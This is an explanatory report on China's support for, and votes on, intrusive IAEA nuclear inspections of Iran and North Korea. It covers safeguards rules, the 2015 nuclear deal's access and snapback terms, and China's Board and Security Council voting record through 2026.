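# China's support for intrusive inspection of Iran and North Korea

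## What do nuclear inspectors do, and when is an inspection intrusive?

Nuclear inspectors check whether countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping that promise. Most work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna. Their work, called safeguards, consists of the accounting, monitoring and inspection that would reveal nuclear material being moved from power stations, laboratories and fuel plants into weapons. Iran and North Korea have both had long disputes with the agency over how much its inspectors may see. China was a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and chaired the Six-Party Talks on North Korea between 2003 and 2008. It also votes in the IAEA's Board of Governors and the UN Security Council, the two bodies that decide how to respond when a country shuts inspectors out.

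### Two classes of state

Inspection is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested in 1964. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states and give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

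Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, but does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states. China joined the treaty only in 1992, as a nuclear-weapon state, so it has never had to accept the inspections that Iran must accept. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, all five have nonetheless signed voluntary offer agreements, which open selected civilian facilities to inspection. The difference between what China asks of Iran and what it accepts at home therefore follows from the treaty, and the same is true of the other four nuclear-weapon states. That difference alone is weak evidence of any particular Chinese attitude to inspectors.

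### From checking the books to searching for what is missing

The basic instrument for everyone else is the comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its standard terms, which come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), work much like a financial audit. The state keeps accounts of all its nuclear material and reports every change, and inspectors check the reports against the plant's records and their own measurements. They may count and weigh material, obtain duplicate samples and put seals on containers, but on a routine inspection they may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, although the agency may make some routine visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and send escorts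 with those it accepts, provided the escorts do not delay them.

The weakness of this kind of audit is that a state can cheat by leaving things undeclared, as Iraq did. Before 1991 inspectors looked for undeclared production at declared facilities but not elsewhere in a country, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, and the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme that year exposed the flaw. Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's governing bodies reaffirmed that a comprehensive agreement covers undeclared material as well as declared. Inspectors already had the right to look for undeclared material, but they had few practical means of using it.

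Most of those means came in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state signs in addition to its safeguards agreement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the model text. A state with a protocol in force must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research (even where no nuclear material is present), the workshops that make certain sensitive equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can then request what the protocol calls complementary access. They may visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice during another inspection there. They may also ask to take environmental samples at a specific location the state never declared.

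These access rights are much narrower than "anytime, anywhere" inspection. The agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and for locations away from nuclear sites it generally needs a question or an inconsistency to resolve. The state normally gets a chance to explain before the agency requests access. If the state cannot provide access to an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means. It can also insist on managed access, such as shrouding equipment or routing inspectors around sensitive areas, to protect commercial or weapons-related secrets, as long as inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion. Nuclear-weapon states have even more latitude because each chooses which of the protocol's measures to accept.

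Many states have legally accepted complementary access, but inspectors use it fairly rarely. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force by the end of 2024, and another 47 had only the agreement. Inspectors carried out 2,262 inspections and 140 complementary accesses between July 2021 and June 2022, or about one access for every sixteen inspections, according to figures that the Japanese project Hiroshima for Peace took from an IAEA report.

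Special inspections are older and more confrontational. The comprehensive agreement itself allows them when the agency considers the information a state has given it inadequate. They can reach places outside the routine list, but the agency must first consult the state, and it obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the Board can declare the access essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay. In the best-known case, according to a United Nations document, the IAEA's Director General asked North Korea in February 1993 for access to two locations thought to hold nuclear waste that might show how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea agreed to continue talks but declined to open the sites. The IAEA says this was the first time such a measure had been taken against an undeclared site.

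The agency has rarely used its power to make special inspections, by either of two differing counts. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, knows of only two attempts, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, written in January 1992, put the number at about half a dozen over the previous twenty years. The definition probably explains much of the difference, because an extra visit to a declared plant also counts as "special" under the 1972 terms.

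Environmental sampling is a technique that lets inspectors learn far more from each visit. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, or collect soil or water, and laboratories search the samples for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The particles can show what took place in a building years earlier, including how highly uranium was enriched there. Cleaning rarely removes all of them. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the long dispute over Iran's past work concerns uranium traces found at undeclared sites, which Iran has not explained.

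Continuous monitoring covers the time between visits. Cameras, electronic seals and measuring instruments record whether anyone has moved material or opened a container, and some send their data straight to the IAEA. Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors can install this equipment only to the extent that the state has agreed in the detailed arrangements for each facility. Permission for remote data transmission also varies from state to state, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. An unbroken record matters because, if a state switches the cameras off, inspectors may never be able to reconstruct what happened in the gap. The 2015 deal with Iran relied heavily on this kind of monitoring.

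The most intrusive inspections fall under another treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in any other member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, though it may use managed access to protect secrets. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. Nuclear safeguards give governments no such power. IAEA officials choose where to ask for access, and other governments can only pass them information. No government requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first quarter-century, so there is little evidence of how well such inspections work.

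In the sense relevant to Iran and North Korea, an inspection is intrusive when it goes beyond declared sites and records, through short-notice access, sampling, staff interviews or continuous monitoring. The boundary is blurred, because routine inspectors also take samples, and a carefully managed visit to a secret site may reveal less than a camera in a declared one. But a government that lets inspectors check what it has declared, and refuses to let them search for what it hasn't, has accepted only the kind of inspection that Iraq was able to evade.

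### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Inspectors cannot punish a state for breaching its safeguards agreement. Under the Statute, the IAEA's founding charter, they report such breaches, known as non-compliance, to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether a breach has occurred, calls on the state to correct it, and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The report to the Security Council is called a referral. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Board may also make a report if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. This is useful when a state has denied inspectors access but no breach has been proven.

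The Board has 35 members with one vote each. It decides everything except the budget and a few other matters by a simple majority of those voting. Abstentions do not count, and no member has a veto. China holds one of the seats set aside for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so it stays on the Board while elected members rotate off. It can speak, lobby and vote, but the other members can outvote it.

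According to VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation, the Statute obliges the Board to report any non-compliance it finds, and there had been six cases by 2022. The Statute sets no deadline, and *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* notes that the Board can take the final steps one after another or all at once. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not refer the case to the Security Council until September 2026. It did so in a separate resolution that passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. China, Russia and Niger voted against. The interval gave diplomats time to bargain. It also made the referral a separate political choice, so a country could vote differently on it than it had on the finding of non-compliance.

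A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China or the other four permanent members. Unlike the Board, the Council can impose sanctions and make demands that bind every UN member. The Board can do little more to penalize a country than cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the Council's resolutions between 2006 and 2010 required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, cooperate fully with the agency's investigation and ratify its Additional Protocol. China could have vetoed any of those resolutions. So even if China is outvoted on whether to send a case to the Council, it can block what the Council might do next, with rare exceptions such as the one the 2015 deal created for restoring old sanctions on Iran.

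### Four things that "support" can mean

Governments and commentators often say that China supports inspections or that it doesn't, and both claims can be true at once. In June 2020 the IAEA Board of Governors considered a resolution asking Iran to admit inspectors to two suspect sites. China's ambassador, Wang Qun, called on Iran to "earnestly implement its obligations" under its safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol. In the same statement, reproduced by the US Institute of Peace (USIP 2020), he rejected the resolution, arguing that the matter was not urgent and that a vote could bring down the 2015 nuclear deal. The resolution passed by 25 votes to 2, with 7 abstentions and only China and Russia voting against it.

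It helps to separate four acts that differ in what they cost and where they leave a trace:

- **Endorsing inspection in words.** A government says that a country should cooperate with the IAEA. This costs almost nothing, and the evidence is in speeches and joint statements.
- **Agreeing to specific access rights.** It accepts a text that fixes what inspectors may see, where and at how much notice. A negotiated deal can do this, and so can a Council resolution.
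- **Voting to censure.** It votes in the Board or the Council to blame a country that has refused access. The price is a quarrel with that country, and the record is a public roll call.
- **Enforcing penalties.** It approves sanctions and then carries them out in its own ports, banks and customs offices, often for years. This is the most expensive and the hardest to observe. It also weighs more in China's case than in most, because of China's trade with both Iran and North Korea.

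A government could sincerely favour wide access for inspectors and still vote against every censure, because it believes that pressure makes a cornered state expel them. Another might use the same argument to protect a friendly state. Votes alone do not show which motive a government has, so the access terms that China has accepted or proposed matter as much as its record on the Board.

Letting inspectors into one's own facilities is separate from all four, and the central question depends on that distinction. The question is whether China objects to intrusive inspection in principle or only when it is the country under inspection. If it objects in principle, it should resist wide access rights anywhere, including in Iran and North Korea. If it objects only to being inspected itself, it should be willing to grant inspectors access abroad that it refuses them at home. A third possibility is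 that China can accept the inspections but objects to punishing countries that turn inspectors away.

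## What inspection of Iran did China agree to in the 2015 nuclear deal?

In 2015 China agreed to inspection of Iran that went well beyond the Additional Protocol, some of it due to last until 2041. It also accepted two procedures in which it had no veto, one for getting inspectors into suspect sites and one for restoring UN sanctions. These terms were part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties lifted sanctions in return. Six days later China and the other fourteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal and reprints it in full.

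### Following the uranium

A state can make the core of a bomb from highly enriched uranium or from plutonium, and the deal restricted both. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. For 15 years Iran could enrich uranium to at most 3.67 per cent, which is suitable for power-station fuel but far below the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons, and could keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched material. For ten years it could enrich with no more than 5,060 of its basic centrifuges, all at its Natanz plant. It promised that for 15 years it would not enrich uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, or separate plutonium from spent fuel. It also agreed to rebuild an unfinished reactor at Arak whose original design could have supplied plutonium for weapons.

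By visiting Iran's declared plants, inspectors could check whether it was keeping to most of these limits there. A secret plant would be harder to detect, so monitoring began much earlier in the production chain than usual.

| What inspectors monitored | How | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | Tracking all of it, home-produced or imported, to the conversion plant | 25 years |
| Centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | Counting and numbering each one, and monitoring the machines that make them | 20 years |
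| Enrichment at Natanz | Daily access on request, with instruments that measure enrichment continuously | 15 years, or longer for the instruments |
| Fordow | Daily access on request | 15 years |
| Surplus centrifuges in storage | Continuous monitoring | 15 years |
| Undeclared sites | Access under a fixed timetable | 15 years |

Ordinary safeguards apply in full only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Ore concentrate, which is mined uranium after its first processing, is not yet that pure, and centrifuge rotor tubes contain no uranium. But a hidden enrichment plant needs both uranium and centrifuges. If inspectors could account for all of Iran's ore concentrate and rotor tubes, Iran would have had to conceal a second supply of each as well as the plant.

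Two other commitments brought Iran closer to what many other countries already accepted. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally, before its parliament had ratified it, and was to seek ratification within about eight years. It also accepted, with no end date, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran had a poor record of disclosing nuclear facilities, since an Iranian opposition group had revealed the Natanz plant in 2002.

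Iran also promised the agency's inspectors long-term visas and office space at nuclear sites, and agreed to increase the number of approved inspectors to between 130 and 150. It would generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans but not Chinese. *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), let an exporting country verify how Iran used certain goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. China could therefore have sent its own officials to check on Chinese exports.

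### Twenty-four days to settle an argument

The Additional Protocol sets no final deadline for a dispute over an undeclared site. The JCPOA did. Suppose the IAEA comes to suspect a workshop that Iran has never declared. On 10 February it tells Iran why and asks for an explanation, a stage with no time limit. The explanation does not satisfy the agency, so on 1 March it requests access, with written reasons, and the clock starts:

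- **By 15 March (14 days)**, Iran and the IAEA must settle the matter between them. Iran may offer something other than a visit, provided it lets the agency verify that nothing improper is going on.
- **By 22 March (7 more days)**, if they have failed, the Joint Commission, a committee of the deal's parties, advises on what Iran must do.
- **By 25 March (3 more days)**, Iran must do it.

Twenty-four days is long enough to strip a building of equipment. Inspectors could probably still find particles of enriched uranium, but computer modelling of a weapon or tests of its explosives, both of which Iran had promised not to do, might leave no such traces. The agency also had to keep its requests to the necessary minimum and could not use them to interfere with military activities, so Iran had grounds to dispute requests for access to any site on an army base. Still, the timetable was added to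 the Additional Protocol's much shorter notice periods to limit how long Iran could keep refusing access.

Five votes in the Joint Commission were enough to settle a dispute over access. The commission had eight members with one vote each: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Iran. The United States, the three European countries and the EU therefore had enough votes to overrule Iran even if China and Russia sided with it. China, Russia and Iran could not have prevented a decision by staying away either, because there was no quorum requirement.

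This changed when the United States left the deal in May 2018. Approving a request for access still required five votes, whatever the number of members, and the Europeans had only four. They now needed the vote of China or Russia, and the two together could have blocked a request. How China would have voted is unknown, because the commission worked in confidence and no vote on access has become public.

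On most other matters the commission decided by consensus, so any member, including China, could stop Iran from taking a new type of centrifuge to the prototype stage or hold up its purchase of nuclear equipment. China agreed to give up that veto when the commission decided on inspections that Iran might not want.

### A veto in reverse

If Iran had still kept the workshop shut on 25 March, no one could have forced entry under the JCPOA, but any of the other parties could have started a formal complaint. The Joint Commission would have had 15 days to resolve it, foreign ministers or an advisory panel another 15, and the commission a final 5, ending on 29 April if there were no extensions. A government that was still dissatisfied and considered the breach significant could then have notified the Security Council and triggered what diplomats call snapback.

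Snapback reversed the usual effect of a veto on sanctions. After a complaint, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically, in this example at the end of 29 May. A permanent member that complained could guarantee their return by vetoing the resolution. A single American, British or French veto would have defeated it even if the other fourteen members, including China, had voted for it. China could not use its own veto to protect Iran, because vetoing the resolution would only have brought the sanctions back.

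China thus agreed in advance that other governments could send inspectors into an Iranian site, and restore UN sanctions, even if China objected. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that China objects to intrusive inspection in principle, and it also counts against the idea that China rejects penalties in all circumstances.

China gave up less than it appears, though. Snapback could restore only the six resolutions that the Council had passed between 2006 and 2010, and China had voted for the sanctions in them. According to *A Nuclear Deal with Chinese Characteristics* (Scott, 2015), drafters had weakened some of these resolutions to win Russian and Chinese support. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed in line with the deal, which protected Chinese business. The mechanism was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, and France,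 Germany and the United Kingdom used it only weeks before then.

China also gained by giving up its veto over the return of sanctions, because this helped to secure their removal. Western governments would have been reluctant to lift sanctions if a Chinese or Russian veto could later stop them from coming back. Reuters' *China's FM says it was 'last chance' for Iran nuclear deal* (2015) reports that Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi, speaking to reporters in Vienna on the day of the deal, mentioned both the timetable for lifting sanctions and their resumption after violations.

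Both the deal and Resolution 2231 contain a clause stating that the terms set no precedent for any other state. The published text does not show who asked for it. Iran had an obvious reason to, and so did any government that might one day face similar demands. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar, had argued in *China and the Iranian Nuclear Negotiations* (2015) that a precedent could benefit China. Rules for Iran could become an informal standard, which China might then apply to countries that worried it, above all Japan with its large stock of weapons-usable material.

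### What China did in the talks

China worked mainly to get Iran to accept a deal. Zhao recounts that President Xi Jinping telephoned Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, in November 2013 to urge him to accept an interim agreement. *China and Iran* (Garver 2016) reports that over the following two years Beijing told Iran that failure would probably mean war and that success would bring large-scale Chinese help for Iran's economy. Garver counts more than a dozen high-level exchanges between the two governments from June 2013 to July 2015, but infers some of their private content from what each side had at stake. China made the economic offer publicly in March 2015, when its ambassador told an audience in Tehran that an agreement would create more investment opportunities.

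China also published its own proposals, five principles in February 2014 and four points at the end of March 2015. Scott summarises the four points as calls for political decisions, compromise, step-by-step reciprocity and a package solution to the remaining issues. They contained no inspection terms. Scott reads the first point as a call for strategic trust between the parties, not just the transparency that the United States emphasised. This is the clearest sign that the Chinese and American outlooks differed. China saw the nuclear programme as a symptom of Iran's quarrel with the United States, and thought more inspectors would not end that quarrel.

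Diplomats and commentators also discussed using Chinese inspectors. In May 2011 China's Foreign Ministry told reporters that China was considering an Iranian invitation to send experts to Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Interfax's *China could send its experts to inspect Iran nuclear facilities*. During the 2013 talks, The Diplomat (2013) relayed a report that China had agreed in principle to supply the lead inspectors, because Iran's Revolutionary Guards might tolerate inspectors from a neutral country but not Americans. In South China Morning Post's *Calls for China to head Iran inspections offer opportunities*, an adviser to the Chinese authorities said that a larger Chinese role had been suggested at the Geneva negotiations. All of these reports are second-hand, and the final deal gives Chinese inspectors no special role. If the reports were right, at least some people in Beijing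 wanted China to help inspect Iran.

### Rebuilding the Arak reactor

China's most concrete contribution was at Arak, where an unfinished reactor was to run on natural uranium and heavy water, a combination well suited to making plutonium for weapons. Wang Yi told reporters in Vienna that China had proposed modifying the reactor and that China and the United States would jointly chair the group in charge, according to China Daily (2015). The claim that China proposed the modification is China's own, but the Chinese, US and Iranian agencies confirmed the joint chairmanship in a statement that October, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Joint Statement of Intent Concerning the Arak Heavy Water Reactor Research Reactor* (2015). China's atomic energy authority also became the group's main channel to Iran.

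The redesign made the inspectors' job easier. Iran had to take out the reactor's core vessel and fill its openings with concrete, so that the IAEA could verify that nobody could use it again. The new reactor would have a maximum power of 20 megawatts and burn slightly enriched uranium. Under the design attached to the deal, each fuel cycle of about 250 days would leave roughly 850 grams of plutonium-239, at a purity of about 78 per cent, below the 93 per cent or more that weapons designers prefer. Iran would send all the spent fuel abroad for as long as the reactor ran, and the IAEA would check the construction against the approved plans.

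In November 2015 the parties agreed that China would take part in both design and construction, the United States would review the design and supply technical support, and the other powers would take smaller roles, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Two subsidiaries of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation did not sign the first commercial contract until April 2017. It covered conceptual design and consulting over the next eight months, according to China Daily's *CNNC signs agreement with Iran on IR-40 retrofit* (2017).

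At Arak, China was in the unusual position of both engineering and jointly supervising work that international inspectors would monitor. China had to reveal little about itself, because the building was Iranian and the design belonged to a shared project. But helping to put a verifiable limit into practice took more effort than voting for one.

### Why China wanted a deal

Outsiders usually mention oil first as the motive. Zhao describes Iran as China's third-largest supplier at the time. Scott puts Iran's share of China's crude imports in 2014 at 9 per cent, level with Iraq and well behind Saudi Arabia's 16 per cent, and concludes that China's dependence was limited. Garver writes that China had also cut its purchases of Iranian oil by 23 per cent over 2012 and 2013, although only US sanctions called for the cut, not any UN resolution. China would probably not have done this if Iranian oil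 had been its main concern.

Fear of war explains the timing better. Garver dates the change in Chinese thinking to 2011 and 2012, when Israeli leaders were openly threatening to attack Iran and the United States was preparing for a possible strike. A war in the Gulf would have hurt China's economy and its plans for new trade routes across Asia, and might have left the United States in sole military command of the region.

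Relations with Washington also gave China a reason to support a deal. Zhao saw the talks as a chance to show that the two countries could cooperate, and thought a deal would make the United States less suspicious of China's growing ties in the Middle East. Scott adds that China wanted to be recognized as a responsible power and a mediator. But she also notes that China had at times linked its help on Iran to US arms sales to Taiwan, so it was partly using its cooperation to bargain.

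China was Iran's main nuclear partner from 1985 to 1997, supplying small research reactors, uranium and help with designing a processing plant. Scott finds no evidence that China assisted any weapons work, but suggests that this history made it more interested in Iran's future programme than in its past one. Under the deal, monitoring of future work would last for decades, while the IAEA had until 15 December 2015 to deliver its final assessment of Iran's past activities. The six powers would then propose a resolution with a view to closing the issue. All six accepted that timetable, so it doesn't prove anything about China's motives in particular.

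Chinese scholars have tended to share their government's view of the dispute. A 2019 discussion in the journal *World Affairs*, whose participants included a former Chinese ambassador to Tehran, held that the real problem was American containment of Iran and that full implementation of the JCPOA was the only realistic solution. *Chinese Perspectives on the Iran Nuclear Issue*, a digest from Peking University's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding, summarises the discussion in English. On this view, inspection is useful because it removes a pretext for pressure on Iran, which is a much stronger reason to support inspectors who find nothing wrong than inspectors who find problems.

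### Praise while Iran complied

Chinese officials said little about inspectors when the deal began. The United States and France stressed tough inspection when the UN Security Council voted on Resolution 2231. China's ambassador, Liu Jieyi, spoke about political commitment and the need for all sides to keep their promises, according to the summary in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

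China's statements became warmer once the IAEA started reporting that Iran was keeping its promises. In 2017 Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying welcomed one such report and hoped that the agency would continue its work with an "objective, unbiased and professional attitude", according to *China Calls for Continued JCPOA Implementation* in the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune. She spoke just after the US ambassador to the UN had visited Vienna to press the agency on inspecting Iranian military sites. IAEA officials had told Reuters that they had no reason to ask for such visits and would not make one "just to send a political signal".

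In 2018, a few months after the United States had left the deal, the IAEA reported that it had visited every site it needed to see. Hua said it was the twelfth report in a row to confirm Iran's compliance and commended both Iran and the inspectors, according to *China Hails IAEA Report on Iran's JCPOA Compliance* by the Iranian news agency Tasnim. By then the inspectors' findings had become China's best argument against Washington, because the United States had left the deal even though the IAEA said Iran was complying.

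Such praise is easy to give, because the findings suited China's case, but it shows that China accepted the IAEA as the judge of Iran's conduct when the agency was using some of the widest inspection powers it had ever had. China did not suggest that these powers were excessive or an affront to Iranian sovereignty. It also did not reject snapback itself when the United States tried to use it in 2020. The Chinese diplomat Dai (2020), in *Statement by the Councilor DAI Huaicheng at the IAEA Board of Governors*, argued that the United States had no right to invoke the procedure after leaving the deal, and called for the full implementation of Resolution 2231.

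### Did China merely go along?

A sceptic could still argue that the terms reflect American and European preferences, and that China simply signed. According to CSIS's *China Headaches for Iran Deal*, the conventional wisdom is that China let Russia do the hard bargaining and then backed whatever Russia backed. Garver gives China's role more weight than most, but still calls the United States and Iran the leading players. The United States submitted the draft of Resolution 2231. Scott and Garver credit China with mediation, lobbying and diplomatic proposals, but neither credits it with writing an inspection clause.

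China was probably not the main author of the inspection terms, but its consent is still informative because it could have withheld it. It could have vetoed Resolution 2231 or abstained, and the weakened sanctions resolutions of earlier years suggest that it knew how to bargain over a text it disliked. If China had a firm principle against surveillance of an entire supply chain, or against a vote on access that it could lose, this was the time to object. China may have softened some of the wording in private, such as the passages on Iran's sovereign rights, but there is no public evidence either way.

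A more serious complication is that Iran had accepted all of these terms before the Council voted, so China had little reason to object on the grounds of Iranian sovereignty. The JCPOA by itself therefore shows only that China will support very intrusive inspection of a country that has agreed to it. The older resolutions are better evidence of whether China will go further, because it voted for them even though Iran had not agreed to their demands, which included ratifying the Additional Protocol.

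## How has China responded when Iran restricted inspectors?

Between 2006 and 2012 China joined the majority whenever the IAEA's Board of Governors or the Security Council pressed Iran over inspections. Since 2020 it has voted against all nine Board resolutions that did so, while still saying that Iran should cooperate with the agency. In November 2026 it went further and, together with Russia and Iran, set out conditions that other governments would have to meet before inspections fully resumed.

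### The voting record

In both tables the counts run in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Board vote | What the Board did or asked of Iran | Count | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Sept 2005 | Found non-compliance, but put off a referral | 22–1–12 | Abstained |
| 4 Feb 2006 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | 27–3–5 | For |
| 27 Nov 2009 | Stop building the Fordow plant, which Iran had kept secret | 25–3–6 | For |
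| 18 Nov 2011 | Answer evidence of past weapons work | 32–2–1 | For |
| 13 Sept 2012 | Cooperate with that investigation, starting with access to sites | 31–1–3 | For |
| 19 June 2020 | Admit inspectors to two undeclared sites | 25–2–7 | Against |
| 8 June 2022 | Explain uranium traces at undeclared sites | 30–2–3 | Against |
| 17 Nov 2022 | Explain the traces as a matter of urgency | 26–2–5 | Against |
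| 5 June 2024 | Explain the traces that were still unresolved | 20–2–12 | Against |
| 21 Nov 2024 | The same, with a full report from the agency to follow | 19–3–12 | Against |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance, but put off a referral | 19–3–11 | Against |
| 20 Nov 2025 | Account for enriched uranium and apply the Additional Protocol | 19–3–12 | Against |
| 10 June 2026 | Declare all nuclear material and let inspectors verify it | 21–3–10 | Against |
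| 9 Sept 2026 | Referred Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 | Against |

China last supported a Board resolution against Iran in September 2012 and first opposed one in June 2020. The Board held no contested vote on Iran in between, so judging by its votes, China could have changed its mind at any time in those eight years.

The Board has found Iran in non-compliance twice, in September 2005 and June 2025. *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's journal, dates the second finding to June 2026, but the resolutions show it was made in 2025. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), adopted on 12 June 2025, the Board "finds" that Iran's failures since 2019 constitute non-compliance. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), adopted a year later, it only "recalls" this finding. Introducing the later text in the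 UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors also dated the Board's decision to "one year ago".

China's record in the Security Council changed in the same way.

| Council vote | Content | Count | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2006 | Resolution 1696: suspend enrichment | 14–1–0 | For |
| 23 Dec 2006 | Resolution 1737: first sanctions, and access for the IAEA to verify the suspension | 15–0–0 | For |
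| 24 March 2007 | Resolution 1747: ban on Iranian arms exports | 15–0–0 | For |
| 3 March 2008 | Resolution 1803: wider sanctions | 14–0–1 | For |
| 27 Sept 2008 | Resolution 1835: earlier demands repeated | 15–0–0 | For |
| 9 June 2010 | Resolution 1929: limits on arms sales to Iran, and a panel of experts to monitor sanctions | 12–2–1 | For |
| 20 July 2015 | Resolution 2231: endorsement of the nuclear deal | 15–0–0 | For |
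| 14 Aug 2020 | US draft to extend the arms restrictions (failed) | 2–2–11 | Against |
| 19 Sept 2025 | Draft to keep sanctions lifted (failed) | 4–9–2 | For |
| 26 Sept 2025 | Chinese and Russian draft to extend Resolution 2231 (failed) | 4–9–2 | For |
| 17 Sept 2026 | US draft to renew the panel of experts (vetoed) | 11–2–2 | Against |

### The years when China voted yes

China abstained in September 2005, when the Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear work. Just over four months later, China voted to send the case to the Security Council. The foreign ministers of the five permanent members had agreed on this in London a few days earlier, on the understanding that the Council would wait until March before acting.

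Iran retaliated by ending its voluntary observance of the Additional Protocol, so inspectors lost the wider access they had had since late 2003. China kept supporting pressure on Iran and voted for all six Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010, even though Iran rejected them throughout. Resolution 1737 required Iran to give the IAEA whatever access it requested to verify that enrichment had stopped. Resolution 1929 required Iran to comply "fully and without qualification" with its safeguards agreement, including the rule on early notice of new facilities.

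China has been willing to demand inspections that the inspected country had not accepted, and to attach penalties, although it bargained the penalties down. But it helped draft these demands. China, Russia, the United States and the three European powers negotiated the main texts among themselves before putting them to a vote, and the Board resolutions of 2009, 2011 and 2012 came from the same group.

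### Five no votes before the final report

From 2019, after the United States had left the nuclear deal, Iran exceeded the deal's limits in stages. A separate dispute concerned traces of processed uranium that inspectors had found at places Iran had never declared. That dispute fell under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which was in force long before the deal and did not depend on it.

In June 2020 China voted against asking Iran to admit inspectors to two of these places. Iran let them into both within about three months. By November the Chinese ambassador, Wang (2020), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Wang Qun at the IAEA Board of Governors*, was encouraging Iran to continue its "full cooperation" and expressing confidence that dialogue could resolve the uranium particle issue. He aimed his criticism at Washington, for leaving the deal and for its policy of "maximum pressure".

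On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring in the nuclear deal. Under a temporary understanding with the IAEA, some cameras stayed on, but Iran kept the recordings. France, Germany and the United Kingdom said they deeply regretted the decision, and Russia's envoy in Vienna hoped it would not last long. The next day a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about both reactions. In the reply printed in Global Times' *China has made great efforts and played a key role* (2021), the spokesman did not criticize Iran or ask it to reverse the decision. He welcomed the temporary understanding and said the key to the deadlock was for the United States to return to the deal and lift sanctions. A Chinese vice foreign minister had spoken to his Iranian counterpart the day before the cut-off. The ministry's account of the call covers a proposed meeting with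 the United States and the lifting of sanctions, but does not mention inspections.

China soon specified the order in which the two sides should act. In the June 2021 *Statement by Minister Counselor Dai Huaicheng at IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Dai (2021) called US withdrawal and pressure "the root causes" of the crisis. Dai said the United States should lift its sanctions first, and Iran should then return to full compliance. The sanctions to be lifted included US penalties on companies in third countries, which had hit Chinese firms, and Dai said China would protect its own "legitimate rights and interests".

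The Board did not vote on Iran again until June 2022. China voted against both resolutions that year and both in 2024. In June 2024 only Russia joined it in voting against, while twelve members abstained, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). The November 2024 resolution led to a comprehensive report on the undeclared sites, which the agency delivered on 31 May 2025.

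Shortly before that report, China still supported the agency but opposed pressure on Iran. In March 2025 its ambassador to the IAEA asked governments to support the agency in "maintaining and strengthening" its safeguards work with Iran, and warned that sanctions and "political confrontations" would damage the NPT itself (Li, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song on Verification and monitoring*). He did not ask Iran in the statement to explain the uranium traces.

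### The strikes of June 2025

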